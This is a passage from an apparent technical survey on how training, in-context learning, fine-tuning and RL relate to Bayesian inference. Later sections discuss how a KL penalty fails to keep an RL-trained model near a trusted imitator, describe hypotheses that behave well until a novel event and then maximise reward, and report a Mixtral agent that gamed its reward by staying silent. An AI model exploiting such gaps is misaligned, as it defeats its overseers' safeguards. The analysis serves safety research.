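On a small digit classifier, test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. These results fit the Bayesian account but don't require it, since any theory in which a moderate amount of noise helps would predict a peak. Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD's noise is not equally strong in all directions, but they argue from earlier experiments that this makes little difference to its effects.

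### The trade-off between loss and volume

Different weights in a neural network can compute the same function, so the best weights often form curves or surfaces along which the loss is constant, rather than a single point at the bottom of a bowl. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, extends Bayesian statistics to such cases. Levine (2026) explains the theory for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*.

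The central quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Up to a logarithmic factor, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. For the loss w², those weights form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. The loss a²b² has two weights, but λ is still 1/2 because the loss is zero along both axes. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the near-optimal volume falls by a factor of 10 when λ is 1/2 and by a factor of ten billion when λ is 5.

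The learning coefficient enters the posterior through the *free energy* of a region of weight space, which is minus the logarithm of the region's total likelihood, weighted by the prior. For a region around a good solution, with n training examples,

free energy ≈ n × average training loss + λ × log n

The region with the lower free energy has the larger share of the posterior. The posterior therefore balances accuracy against volume, and accuracy counts for more as the amount of data grows. Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.001 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 10. With 10,000 examples, A's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to B's, but its smaller volume raises it by about 92, so nearly all the posterior is on B. With 200,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 200 and the smaller volume raises it by about 122, so the posterior is on A. The switch comes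 at about 117,000 examples. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ gains a larger share as the data grow. If its λ is lower by 1/2, its share is about 100 times the other's at 10,000 examples.

These are probabilities of whole regions of weights, so a region can have the highest probability because it contains many nearly equivalent solutions, even if the single most probable setting of the weights (the MAP choice) lies outside it. The λ log n term also determines how the bound on deceptive hypotheses grows when hypotheses have continuous weights.

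Watanabe's theorem makes "simpler" precise as having a lower learning coefficient, λ, rather than fewer weights. A lower λ also means better prediction, because in the Bayesian setting the expected error on new data, measured as a KL divergence, is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem applies in the limit of large n. It assumes that the model is real-analytic, which is a kind of smoothness, and that some setting of the weights matches the true source exactly, which is a form of realizability.

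### Whether gradient descent makes the same trade

The theorem describes the posterior rather than gradient descent. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometric account also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. He poses part of this question as a problem for mathematicians, and proposes that they try it first in networks simple enough to solve by hand.

A result about Langevin sampling comes closest to an answer. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied weights that have reached zero loss and keep moving under a small step size, with noise of equal strength in every direction. One of his examples is a family of losses that includes x⁴y², which is zero on both axes but has a wider valley along the y-axis. At a distance of 1 from the origin, the points with a loss below 0.0001 extend 0.1 to either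 side of the y-axis and only 0.01 to either side of the x-axis. The corresponding learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2.

In Larsson's informal calculation for this family, weights that start on the x-axis drift towards the origin, with a pull that grows without limit as they approach it, then pass onto the y-axis and never return. The gradient is zero all along both axes, so the drift comes entirely from the noise and the different widths of the valleys. For general losses of this type, Larsson derived a candidate description of the long-run motion, in which weights pass to regions with ever lower learning coefficients. He did not prove that the actual process converges to this description. The result doesn't cover the uneven noise of ordinary SGD or networks built from ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero.

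*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalise. The task was addition modulo a prime number. For small networks whose units square their inputs, the researchers derived formulas for the learning coefficients of memorising and generalising solutions. The generalising solutions had lower coefficients, so the posterior gives them more weight when both fit equally well. In experiments, the researchers' estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

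This supports the theory's ranking of solutions, but the researchers distinguish that ranking from the timing of the change between them. In Watanabe's theory, the posterior moves from one solution to another as data accumulate. In grokking, the data set is fixed and only the number of training steps grows, so the optimiser's dynamics determine when the change occurs. If training stops before then, it produces the memorising network, even though most of the posterior probability is on the generalising one.

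### Random networks that fit the data

Researchers can also test the training sense without Gaussian processes, by drawing random weights until some fit the training data, a method known as *guess and check*. It samples directly from the posterior over networks that classify every training example correctly, so it works at any width. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that the architecture explains most of a network's ability to generalise and that SGD adds little.

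Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of that finding to an unusual choice of starting weights. With each method, SGD and guess and check, they collected 2,000 convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as the earlier study had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard scale for the starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve.

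The change of scale makes this a strong objection. In a ReLU network of the kind tested, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not the classifications. The posterior over classifications is therefore the same for both starting scales, but SGD's results are very different. SGD can match the posterior at one scale at most, and it came closer at the scale developers avoid.

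Peleg and Hein also explain the difference. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD effectively stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps changing the network and increases the *margin*, the distance between the training images and the boundary where the classification changes. When they started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

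They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check, which indicates that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and no better or worse under SGD. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

These findings and the million-run experiment can both be correct. Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images for most comparisons. With so few examples, the posterior still includes many poor functions, so SGD has plenty of room to do better. Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. Their Bayesian samples also had to fit numerical targets of −1 and +1, which is stricter than getting the sign right and probably favours wider margins. Peleg and Hein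 object that the Gaussian-process calculation assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Either way, their results rule out the claim that the posterior alone determines what SGD finds, though it may still determine most of it when data are plentiful.

### Symmetries and starting points

A sharper mathematical objection concerns networks in which two weights can compensate for each other. If a network multiplies its input by u and then by w, only the product matters, so u = 2 and w = 3 compute the same function as u = 6 and w = 1. Plain gradient descent in very small steps leaves u² − w² unchanged. But *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) proved that the noise in SGD drives this difference to zero, so the weights end up equal in size.

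The Bayesian posterior gives some probability to every region of weight space, whereas SGD's long-run distribution lies entirely on a set with no volume, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite in either direction. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that using SGD to approximate a posterior may be fundamentally inappropriate for models with such symmetries, which include ReLU networks and the attention mechanism in transformers.

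This refutes the weight version of the training sense for the model that Ziyin and colleagues solved. It does not by itself refute the function version, because two distributions over weights can be infinitely far apart and still give every product u × w the same probability. In this model, however, the distributions over products also differ. If the input and the target are positively correlated, the product never settles on a negative value. If the step size is too large relative to the batch, both weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. The model is a minimal linear one, and Ziyin and colleagues note that more realistic models remain to be studied.

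*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines which of several equivalent sets of weights SGD reaches. Its simplest network learns to copy a number from noisy examples, and it succeeds whenever its two effective weights multiply to 1. SGD quickly reaches the curve of such pairs, then drifts slowly along it until both weights are 1 or both are −1, depending on where it started. The average squared gradient is smallest at those two points, where it is 8, compared with 17 at the pair 2 and 1/2. In larger networks, the weights SGD settled on changed with the noise in the labels. They also changed when the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two, even though the network could still compute exactly the same functions. Which of the equivalent weights SGD reaches makes no difference to the network's current outputs, but any further training starts from those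 weights.

The training sense is a claim about frequencies over many random starts, so the result of a single run can depend on its starting point. This claim has a problem if the frequencies depend on something that the posterior leaves out, such as the scale of the starting weights or the length of the run. Levine describes linear networks that learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones, with long plateaus in between. If training ends on a plateau, the network lacks the remaining weaker patterns, even if the complete solution has high posterior probability.

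### Evidence from language models

Nobody can train a large language model a million times to count the results. Guess and check is no easier, because random answers match 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 attempts, and each extra label halves the chance. Mingard and colleagues' closest experiment to language modeling used a recurrent network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They trained it 10,000 times on 45,000 reviews, compared its answers on 50 others with the Bayesian probabilities, and found what they call a "reasonable correlation". Sorting reviews into two groups is a much simpler task than predicting text.

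Research on language models has mostly used singular learning theory, starting from a network that training has already produced. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers place a bell-curve prior around the trained weights, sample nearby weights from the resulting posterior with a form of noisy gradient descent, and treat this neighbourhood as a "local Bayesian model". They can use the samples to estimate a local learning coefficient and follow it through training. In small language models, changes in this estimate have coincided with new linguistic abilities. Levine reports that related methods have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-weight language model.

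Hitchcock and colleagues also trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. They used the local posterior to predict that grids with fewer filled squares would be more useful for learning about such paths. When they retrained the network with more of those grids, it did learn faster.

This is good evidence that the posterior near a trained network contains information about how the network learns, but weak evidence that training picks networks roughly as a Bayesian posterior would. The prior is centred on the weights that SGD found, and the method would work the same way if SGD had reached those weights for reasons unrelated to volume. A direct test would need the kind of counting that Mingard and colleagues did, which may be feasible for very small transformers trained on artificial text.

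## The view that both are levels of one Bayesian process

Someone who buys coins from an unfamiliar mint has to learn what kinds of coin the mint makes and which kind they are holding. Flips of earlier coins are mostly evidence about the first question, and flips of the current coin mostly about the second. Statisticians call a model with this structure *hierarchical*. Some researchers propose that language models learn in the same way. On their view, training text and prompts are both evidence, and the network incorporates training text slowly through its weights and a prompt immediately through its activations.

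Bayes' rule applies in the same way to evidence from training and evidence from the context. A model trained only on recipes should make similar predictions to a model trained on all kinds of text and then given the first lines of a recipe. It is harder to establish whether training works like the upper level of a two-level Bayesian calculation.

### Learning the tasks or learning the family

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this view in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They drew D tasks from a broad family, with D ranging from 4 to 4,096, and trained small transformers only on sequences from those tasks. A network could lower its loss by learning the D tasks individually or by learning the family they came from.

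They used three settings. In the first, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. In the second, each task is a list of regression coefficients. The network receives inputs with their noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In the third, each task is an item, represented by a list of numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. A sequence contains many noisy items with their labels, then repeats one of the items without its label, and the network predicts the missing label.

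For each setting, the researchers worked out two Bayesian posterior predictives with different priors. The *memorising predictor*, M, has a prior that covers only the D training tasks, and the *generalising predictor*, G, has one that covers the whole family.

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Averages the D training urns, weighting each by how probable it makes the draws so far | (count of this type + 1) / (draws so far + number of types) |
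| Regression | Averages the D training coefficient lists, weighting each by e^(−squared error / 2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance | Ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero |
| Classification | Averages the labels of the D training items, weighting each by its closeness to the query | Uses the labelled items in the context |

Suppose we replace the urns with two training coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and the context contains 55 heads in 100 flips. M assigns almost all of its posterior probability to the 80% coin and predicts heads with probability 0.80. G uses Laplace's formula and predicts 56/102, or about 0.55. M has the lower expected loss on sequences from the two training coins, but G usually does better on sequences from other coins.

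By the log-loss argument, a perfectly trained network would match M however large D is. The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained behaved like M when there were few tasks, but when there were many, they behaved like G for as long as training lasted. At intermediate values of D, the networks first resembled G and later moved towards M, so they lost some of their ability to handle new tasks. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*.

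Some earlier studies called networks that behave like G non-Bayesian, because G isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether these networks are Bayesian depends on what the prior covers. A learner whose prior favours simple strategies can reasonably prefer G until it has seen enough data to justify the more complicated M.

### Loss against complexity

The upper level of their model is a posterior over the two strategies. Its log odds are

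log [P(M | training) / P(G | training)] = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower M's average loss on the training tasks is than G's, and ΔK is the penalty for M's greater complexity. The first term is the evidence from the data, and the second comes from the prior.

An ideal Bayesian's evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent 1 − α makes the network's evidence grow more slowly, because a network learns less from each example. The researchers derived this form from the common finding that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training. For the prior, they gave a strategy of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). K would ideally be the length of the shortest program that implements the strategy, but no algorithm can compute that length. Instead, they wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code together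 with any data it needs, and used the smallest size that four compression programs produced. M needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity rises with D.

Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 20. After 10,000 steps, the evidence term is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the log odds are −10, so nearly all the probability is on G. The odds are even at 40,000 steps. M's probability rises from 0.12 at 32,400 steps to 0.88 at 48,400, so the change is quick once it starts. Doubling ΔK would move the crossover to 160,000 steps. Adding tasks raises ΔK and also tends to lower ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike as the training tasks cover more of the family. The model therefore predicts that the time to the crossover grows faster than D.

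The experiments supported this, except that with 256 and 512 urns the networks moved towards M more slowly than the formula predicted. The researchers had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps, respectively, to see the crossover in those two runs, compared with 100,000 steps for smaller numbers of urns.

Wider networks also memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. If that holds more generally, larger models penalise complexity less. The result also means that the in-context prior depends partly on the architecture, as the prior does in the training sense.

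### One network, two strategies

At inference, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = P(M | training) × M(next | context) + P(G | training) × G(next | context)

If M has a posterior probability of 0.6, the prediction after 55 heads in 100 flips is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.70.

The formula has only three free parameters, α, β and γ. The researchers fitted them separately for each combination of setting, context length, task size and network width, using the networks' predictions on 80% of the pairs of N and D and keeping the rest for testing. For many of these combinations, fitting a separate average at every checkpoint would have taken more than 900 parameters. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression, had an agreement of 0.92 with them for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for urns. These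 are very good fits for so few parameters, and they held across 72 maps of training time against task diversity.

In this model, a single network's output fits a weighted average of strategies, and a posterior probability of 0.6 for M means that M has 60% of the weight in that network's prediction. In the training sense, as Mingard and colleagues tested it, 0.6 would mean that 60% of training runs return a particular function. A posterior over functions would also give a blend of M and G its own probability, because the blend is itself a function, but this model doesn't. The experiment therefore supports a third use of "posterior", and it doesn't show how often repeated training runs would produce the same function.

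The averaging is less surprising, because a network that moved smoothly from one function to another for any reason would produce something like a weighted average on the way. The stronger evidence is that a formula built from loss and complexity gives the right weights, including at values of N and D that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But the formula only describes the network's behaviour. It doesn't identify any part of the network that computes M or G, or explain how gradient descent trades off loss against complexity.

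The formula also departs from Bayes' rule at inference. It keeps the weights on M and G fixed while the network processes the context, whereas a full hierarchical Bayesian would update them. In the coin example, the sequence with 55 heads is about two million times as probable under G as under M. A full Bayesian who began with 0.6 on M would move almost all the weight to G and predict 0.55, whereas the formula gives 0.70. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from the training tasks, where M and G rarely assign such different probabilities. Prompts from new tasks would distinguish the two versions.

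The choice of experiments also limits the results. All the data are artificial, and in these settings two strategies account for most of what the networks do. The researchers excluded the earliest part of training, when neither strategy fits the networks' behavior. They expect their approach to extend to a task with Markov chains, for which other researchers have found four strategies. Ordinary text presumably supports many more strategies, which nobody has listed.

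### The same transition in singular learning theory

A few months earlier, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025) had explained the regression case with singular learning theory. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sets of 1 to 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each sequence had 16 examples with eight-dimensional inputs.

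For intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' error on new tasks fell and then rose again. The researchers also recorded every network's outputs at many points in training, on 512 sequences from a task that all the training sets shared. They plotted these outputs along the two directions in which the outputs varied most. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network's path in the plot bent towards ridge regression before it turned towards the memorising predictor. The two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

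Regression with a single coefficient shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 2, the noise variance is 0.125, and the first example has an input of 1 and an output of 1.4. The memorising predictor weights the two slopes by 0.69 and 0.31 and estimates a slope of 1.31. Ridge regression estimates 1.4/1.125, or 1.24. If many more examples come from a line with a slope of 1.4, ridge regression converges on 1.4, while the memorising predictor settles on 1, the nearer training slope.

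Carroll and colleagues attribute the network's learning the less accurate solution first, and later losing it, to a trade-off between loss and the learning coefficient. Ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training tasks, so the posterior favours it while data are scarce and favours the memorising solution once there are more data. Their estimates of the learning coefficient during training supported this account, which uses the training sense of "Bayesian" to explain which in-context predictor a network has at a given time.

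The two studies measure complexity differently, and each measure has a weakness. As Wurgaft and colleagues note, the learning coefficient depends on the architecture and can't be calculated directly for an ideal predictor, so the account by Carroll and colleagues remains qualitative. The size of compressed Python code can be calculated for any predictor, but an operation that takes one line of Python may be hard for a transformer to implement. Both approaches lead to a similar formula for the posterior odds, which modestly supports the trade-off. Neither study counts the outcomes of repeated runs.

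### A claimed link to Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present one theorem that training approximates the Solomonoff prior over computer programs and another that next-token prediction approximates inference with that prior. If both held, Solomonoff induction would describe both training and inference within a context.

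The first proof builds a program that prints a given string x and continues it. The program contains a compressed version of x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for the continuation. A trained language model does the decompression, and the better it predicts x, the shorter the compressed version is. Wan and Mei add up 2^(−program length) over all possible seeds. This sum can't exceed the Solomonoff prior of x, which adds up the same quantity over every program that produces x. They argue that the sum approaches the prior as the training loss falls.

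The upper bound is sound, but it doesn't describe selection by training. The sum runs over the random seeds of one trained network, which contribute only a constant factor of about 1.64. It includes no competing networks and no probability that SGD would return any of them. The proof also leaves the weights out of the program by building them into the computer that runs it. The theory allows this up to a constant factor, but for a billion weights of 16 bits each, that factor could be as large as 2 to the power of 16 billion.

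The convergence claim is even weaker. A lower loss means shorter codes for typical text. But a network's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to one, so making some strings more probable makes others less probable. A(x) therefore falls for some strings during training, and the proof puts no limit on the gap that remains for the rest.

The second theorem depends on the first. Its proof replaces the ratio S(x followed by the next token)/S(x) with the same ratio for A, on the grounds that A approximates S, and then shows that the ratio for A is proportional to the network's own next-token probability. This second step uses a long context and the standard fact that a predictor can compress a string to about as many bits as its log loss. It would work for a bad predictor too, because it only converts probabilities into code lengths and back. The theorem therefore depends on the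 replacement, which an upper bound doesn't justify. Suppose S gives 0.08 to x followed by 0 and 0.02 to x followed by 1, while A gives them 0.002 and 0.008. A is below S in both cases, but the probability of a 1 is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under S.

Wan and Mei also report that prompts worked better in text classification when they chose examples on which the model was less confident. But many theories of learning would predict that difficult examples help. The results from artificial tasks support a two-level account much better than these theorems do.

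### Prompts and steering

Researchers have applied the same approach to language models that people use. *Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. A common way to make the vector is to average the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and take the difference. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a prompt supplies evidence for a concept and steering changes the concept's prior. The two add up in log odds:

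log odds of the concept = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is now the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the model's initial log odds.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt, such as a narcissistic one. Prompts contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer a further question in the same way. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not. For instance, if b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the switch comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number to 16.

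This extends the two-level picture beyond artificial data, though only to choices between two alternatives. The researchers fitted averages over many prompts, and the fit broke down when they steered too strongly. Steering had no clear effect on some other models. Calling the shift a change in the "prior" is also a choice of description, because any shift that is the same for every prompt could equally be a fixed piece of extra evidence, and the model's answers would look the same. These tests support the addition in log odds better than the division into prior and evidence.

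### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as conditioning

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the view to the stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, so the same derivation applies. With ideal data, a fine-tuned network and a network given examples in its prompt both approximate the same posterior predictive distribution.

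Reinforcement learning needs a different argument. Developers often have the model maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence of the new model from the reference (this β has nothing to do with the complexity exponent above). The best possible solution has a simple form:

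new probability of an output ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / β)

This looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and e^(reward/β) as the likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The probability of B rises to 0.45 when β is 0.5 and to 0.94 when β is 0.2.

The result is a posterior over outputs, and it involves no uncertainty about which network to adopt. The reward isn't an observation, since the developers choose it along with β. If the reference model is a mixture over latent tasks, the formula multiplies each task's weight by the average of e^(reward/β) over that task's outputs. This conditioning can make a very unlikely task the most probable one. For example, a task might start with a weight of 1 in 10,000. If its outputs always earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and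 β is 0.1, its weight rises to 0.69 after normalization.

Fan limits the claim to the objectives and the form of the updates, since a shared target doesn't determine where a limited amount of training will end. In experiments on a model with four billion weights, two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, moved the weights in almost exactly the same direction as long as the training samples stayed close to the reference model. When they did not, the cosine similarity between the two methods' updates fell from 1.00 to between 0.11 and 0.36. A third method, which fine-tunes on samples weighted by reward and has the same ideal solution, moved the weights in a quite different direction even when the samples stayed close, with a similarity to GRPO of 0.1 to 0.2.

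Fan also suggests why examples in the prompt can reportedly make heavily trained reasoning models worse. Reinforcement learning usually rewards answers to prompts without examples, so nothing in that stage trains the model to approximate the right posterior when examples are present. If this is correct, later training can damage the in-context inference that the model learned in pretraining.

### Why staying close to a Bayesian imitator is not enough

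The penalty in reinforcement learning is meant partly as a safeguard. If the reference model imitates people who avoid certain actions, a model that stays close to it should avoid them too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this fails when the reference model is a good Bayesian.

Part of the problem is that a model with a small KL divergence from an imitator can still have a large one from the person imitated. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is a good one, because the person's divergence from it is only about 0.01. A new model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the new model sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

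Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction and encounters an event E that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is another that agrees with it until E and then acts to maximise the reward. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and a few other details. If that takes 30 extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least about a billionth of the first one's prior weight. Training data can't change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until E happens.

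The imitator alone would very rarely act on the second hypothesis. An optimiser can make the switch to it happen, adding at most about 30 bits of divergence in total over the rest of the model's lifetime. The added hypotheses closely resemble deceptive ones. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

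They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The total divergence for a conversation was capped at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also fell silent, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, which was high enough to make silence worthwhile. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continuing the silence added little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better than this agent's 89% of the time.

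With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could stay silent only part of the time. That budget allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget. A small divergence per token therefore gives little assurance if the total is large enough to allow the switch to silence.

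The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral doesn't explicitly perform Bayesian inference. Silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to reward, whereas the theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable. But the objection applies even to a well-trained imitator, because it comes from giving some probability to many hypotheses, which also makes Bayesian prediction good.

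Their proposed remedy replaces averaging with a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three equally weighted hypotheses give an action 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the mixture gives it 0.13 and the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities can sum to less than one, and the system queries a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, a model that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted person. The guarantee requires realizability, and nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

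## What the bound on deceptive hypotheses says and what it requires

A mixture can give most of its prior weight to deceptive hypotheses and still have a limit on its total prediction error. The limit depends only on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. It holds no matter how many deceptive hypotheses there are or when they make their false predictions.

### Why a mixture's total loss is limited

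Suppose the hypotheses P₁, P₂ and so on have prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The mixture M gives a whole sequence of observations x the probability

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If T is the true hypothesis and w is its prior weight, then

M(x) ≥ w × T(x)

This property is *mixture dominance*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

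−ln M(x) ≤ −ln T(x) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, each given the ones before it. So −ln M(x) is the mixture's cumulative log loss, which exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w). This holds for every sequence of any length, so the cumulative expected excess log loss is also at most ln(1/w).

Ray Solomonoff found a version of this result for universal prediction in 1978. As stated in Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is also at most ln(1/w). So the expected number of rounds in which the mixture's probability for a symbol is off by more than 0.1 is at most 100 × ln(1/w). For a prior weight of 1/1,000, that is 691 rounds, even if the sequence never ends.

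The bound limits the total error that deceptive hypotheses can cause in the mixture's predictions. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 1/1,024, the limit is 6.93. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty, but deceptive hypotheses lower the mixture's probability for the outcome to 1/2. Each time this happens, the total error rises by 0.69 and the posterior weight of the true hypothesis doubles. After ten such rounds, the true hypothesis has all the weight and the total error has reached the limit.

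All the loss that the bound allows can also fall in one round. Suppose 99% of the prior weight is on hypotheses that match the truth for 999,999 rounds and then all fail together. The mixture predicts perfectly until the millionth round, when it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.01. Its total loss is only 4.6, but no one could have foreseen the failure from its earlier predictions.

Log loss also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. If the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to every outcome that occurs, and a system acts on predictions sampled from the mixture, its expected number of errors is at most ln(1/w), because the chance of an error, 1 − p, is never larger than the log loss, −ln p. If no error can do more than B units of harm, the expected total harm is at most B × ln(1/w). This guarantee is useful for a system that recommends films, but of little use if a single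 false prediction could lead to an irreversible disaster.

### One hundred hypotheses

In one example, 100 hypotheses each have a prior weight of 0.01 and make their predictions with certainty. One is true, and the other 99 are deceptive. Hypothesis k, for k from 1 to 99, is right before round k and wrong from round k on. The outcome of each of the first 99 rounds therefore rules out one more hypothesis.

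In round 1, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 99/100. Hypothesis 1 then drops out, so the probability in round 2 is 98/99, and so on down to 1/2 in round 99. The product of these probabilities is 1/100, so the total log loss is ln 100, or 4.6, which is exactly the limit. From round 100 on, the mixture predicts perfectly. Other ways of using the same hypotheses do worse:

| Method | Result over 1,000 rounds |
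|---|---|
| Mixture, updated every round | Total log loss of 4.6 |
| One hypothesis, redrawn from the posterior every round | 4.2 expected errors |
| MAP, with the least favourable tie-breaking | 99 errors |
| One hypothesis, drawn before round 1 and then kept | About 941 expected errors |
| Average with weights fixed at 0.01 | Total log loss of about 4,246 |

Redrawing a hypothesis every round gives an error probability of 1/100 in round 1, 1/99 in round 2 and 1/2 in round 99. Over all 99 rounds, the probabilities add up to about 4.2. In each round, following a freshly drawn hypothesis is the same as sampling a prediction from the mixture, so redrawing keeps the benefit of averaging.

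MAP uses only the most probable hypothesis. Here all the surviving hypotheses are equally probable, so the result depends on how MAP breaks ties. If it always picks the hypothesis that will fail soonest, it errs in each of the first 99 rounds. MAP would make the same 99 errors without ties if the prior weights fell very slightly from hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 99, with the truth last.

Poland and Hutter use a general form of this example, with any number of hypotheses. They proved that the total squared error of one version of MAP is at most 1/w + ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. The example shows that this limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. For a truth with a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, the mixture's limit is about 21 and MAP's is about a billion. A large total does not always mean that large errors persist. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*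 describes a case in which a fair coin is the truth and the alternatives are coins with smaller and smaller biases. MAP's total error is again of order 1/w, but the error in each round soon becomes tiny. In another example, the error stays large for about 1/w rounds, which the paper calls critical. Deceptive hypotheses produce this more serious kind of error.

A frozen draw does far worse than MAP because it never switches hypotheses. A hypothesis drawn before round 1 is deceptive with probability 0.99, and deceptive hypothesis k makes 1,001 − k errors in 1,000 rounds. The average over all 100 hypotheses, including the true one, is about 941 errors. Testing the hypotheses for 50 rounds before drawing helps little. It eliminates half of them, but the true one still has a posterior probability of only 1/50, and a hypothesis drawn then makes an average of about 907 errors in the remaining 950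 rounds.

The last row of the table shows that averaging is not enough without updating. If the weights stay at 0.01, the average gives the true outcome a probability of 0.01 in every round from round 99 on, and each of those rounds adds 4.6 to the loss.

### What a system needs for the bound to hold

The bound is useful for a system that meets four requirements. The system must average over its hypotheses or draw a new one for each prediction, and it must update on true outcomes during use. Its hypotheses must include the true one, and the prior weight of the true hypothesis must not be too small. The bound does not establish whether trained networks meet these requirements.

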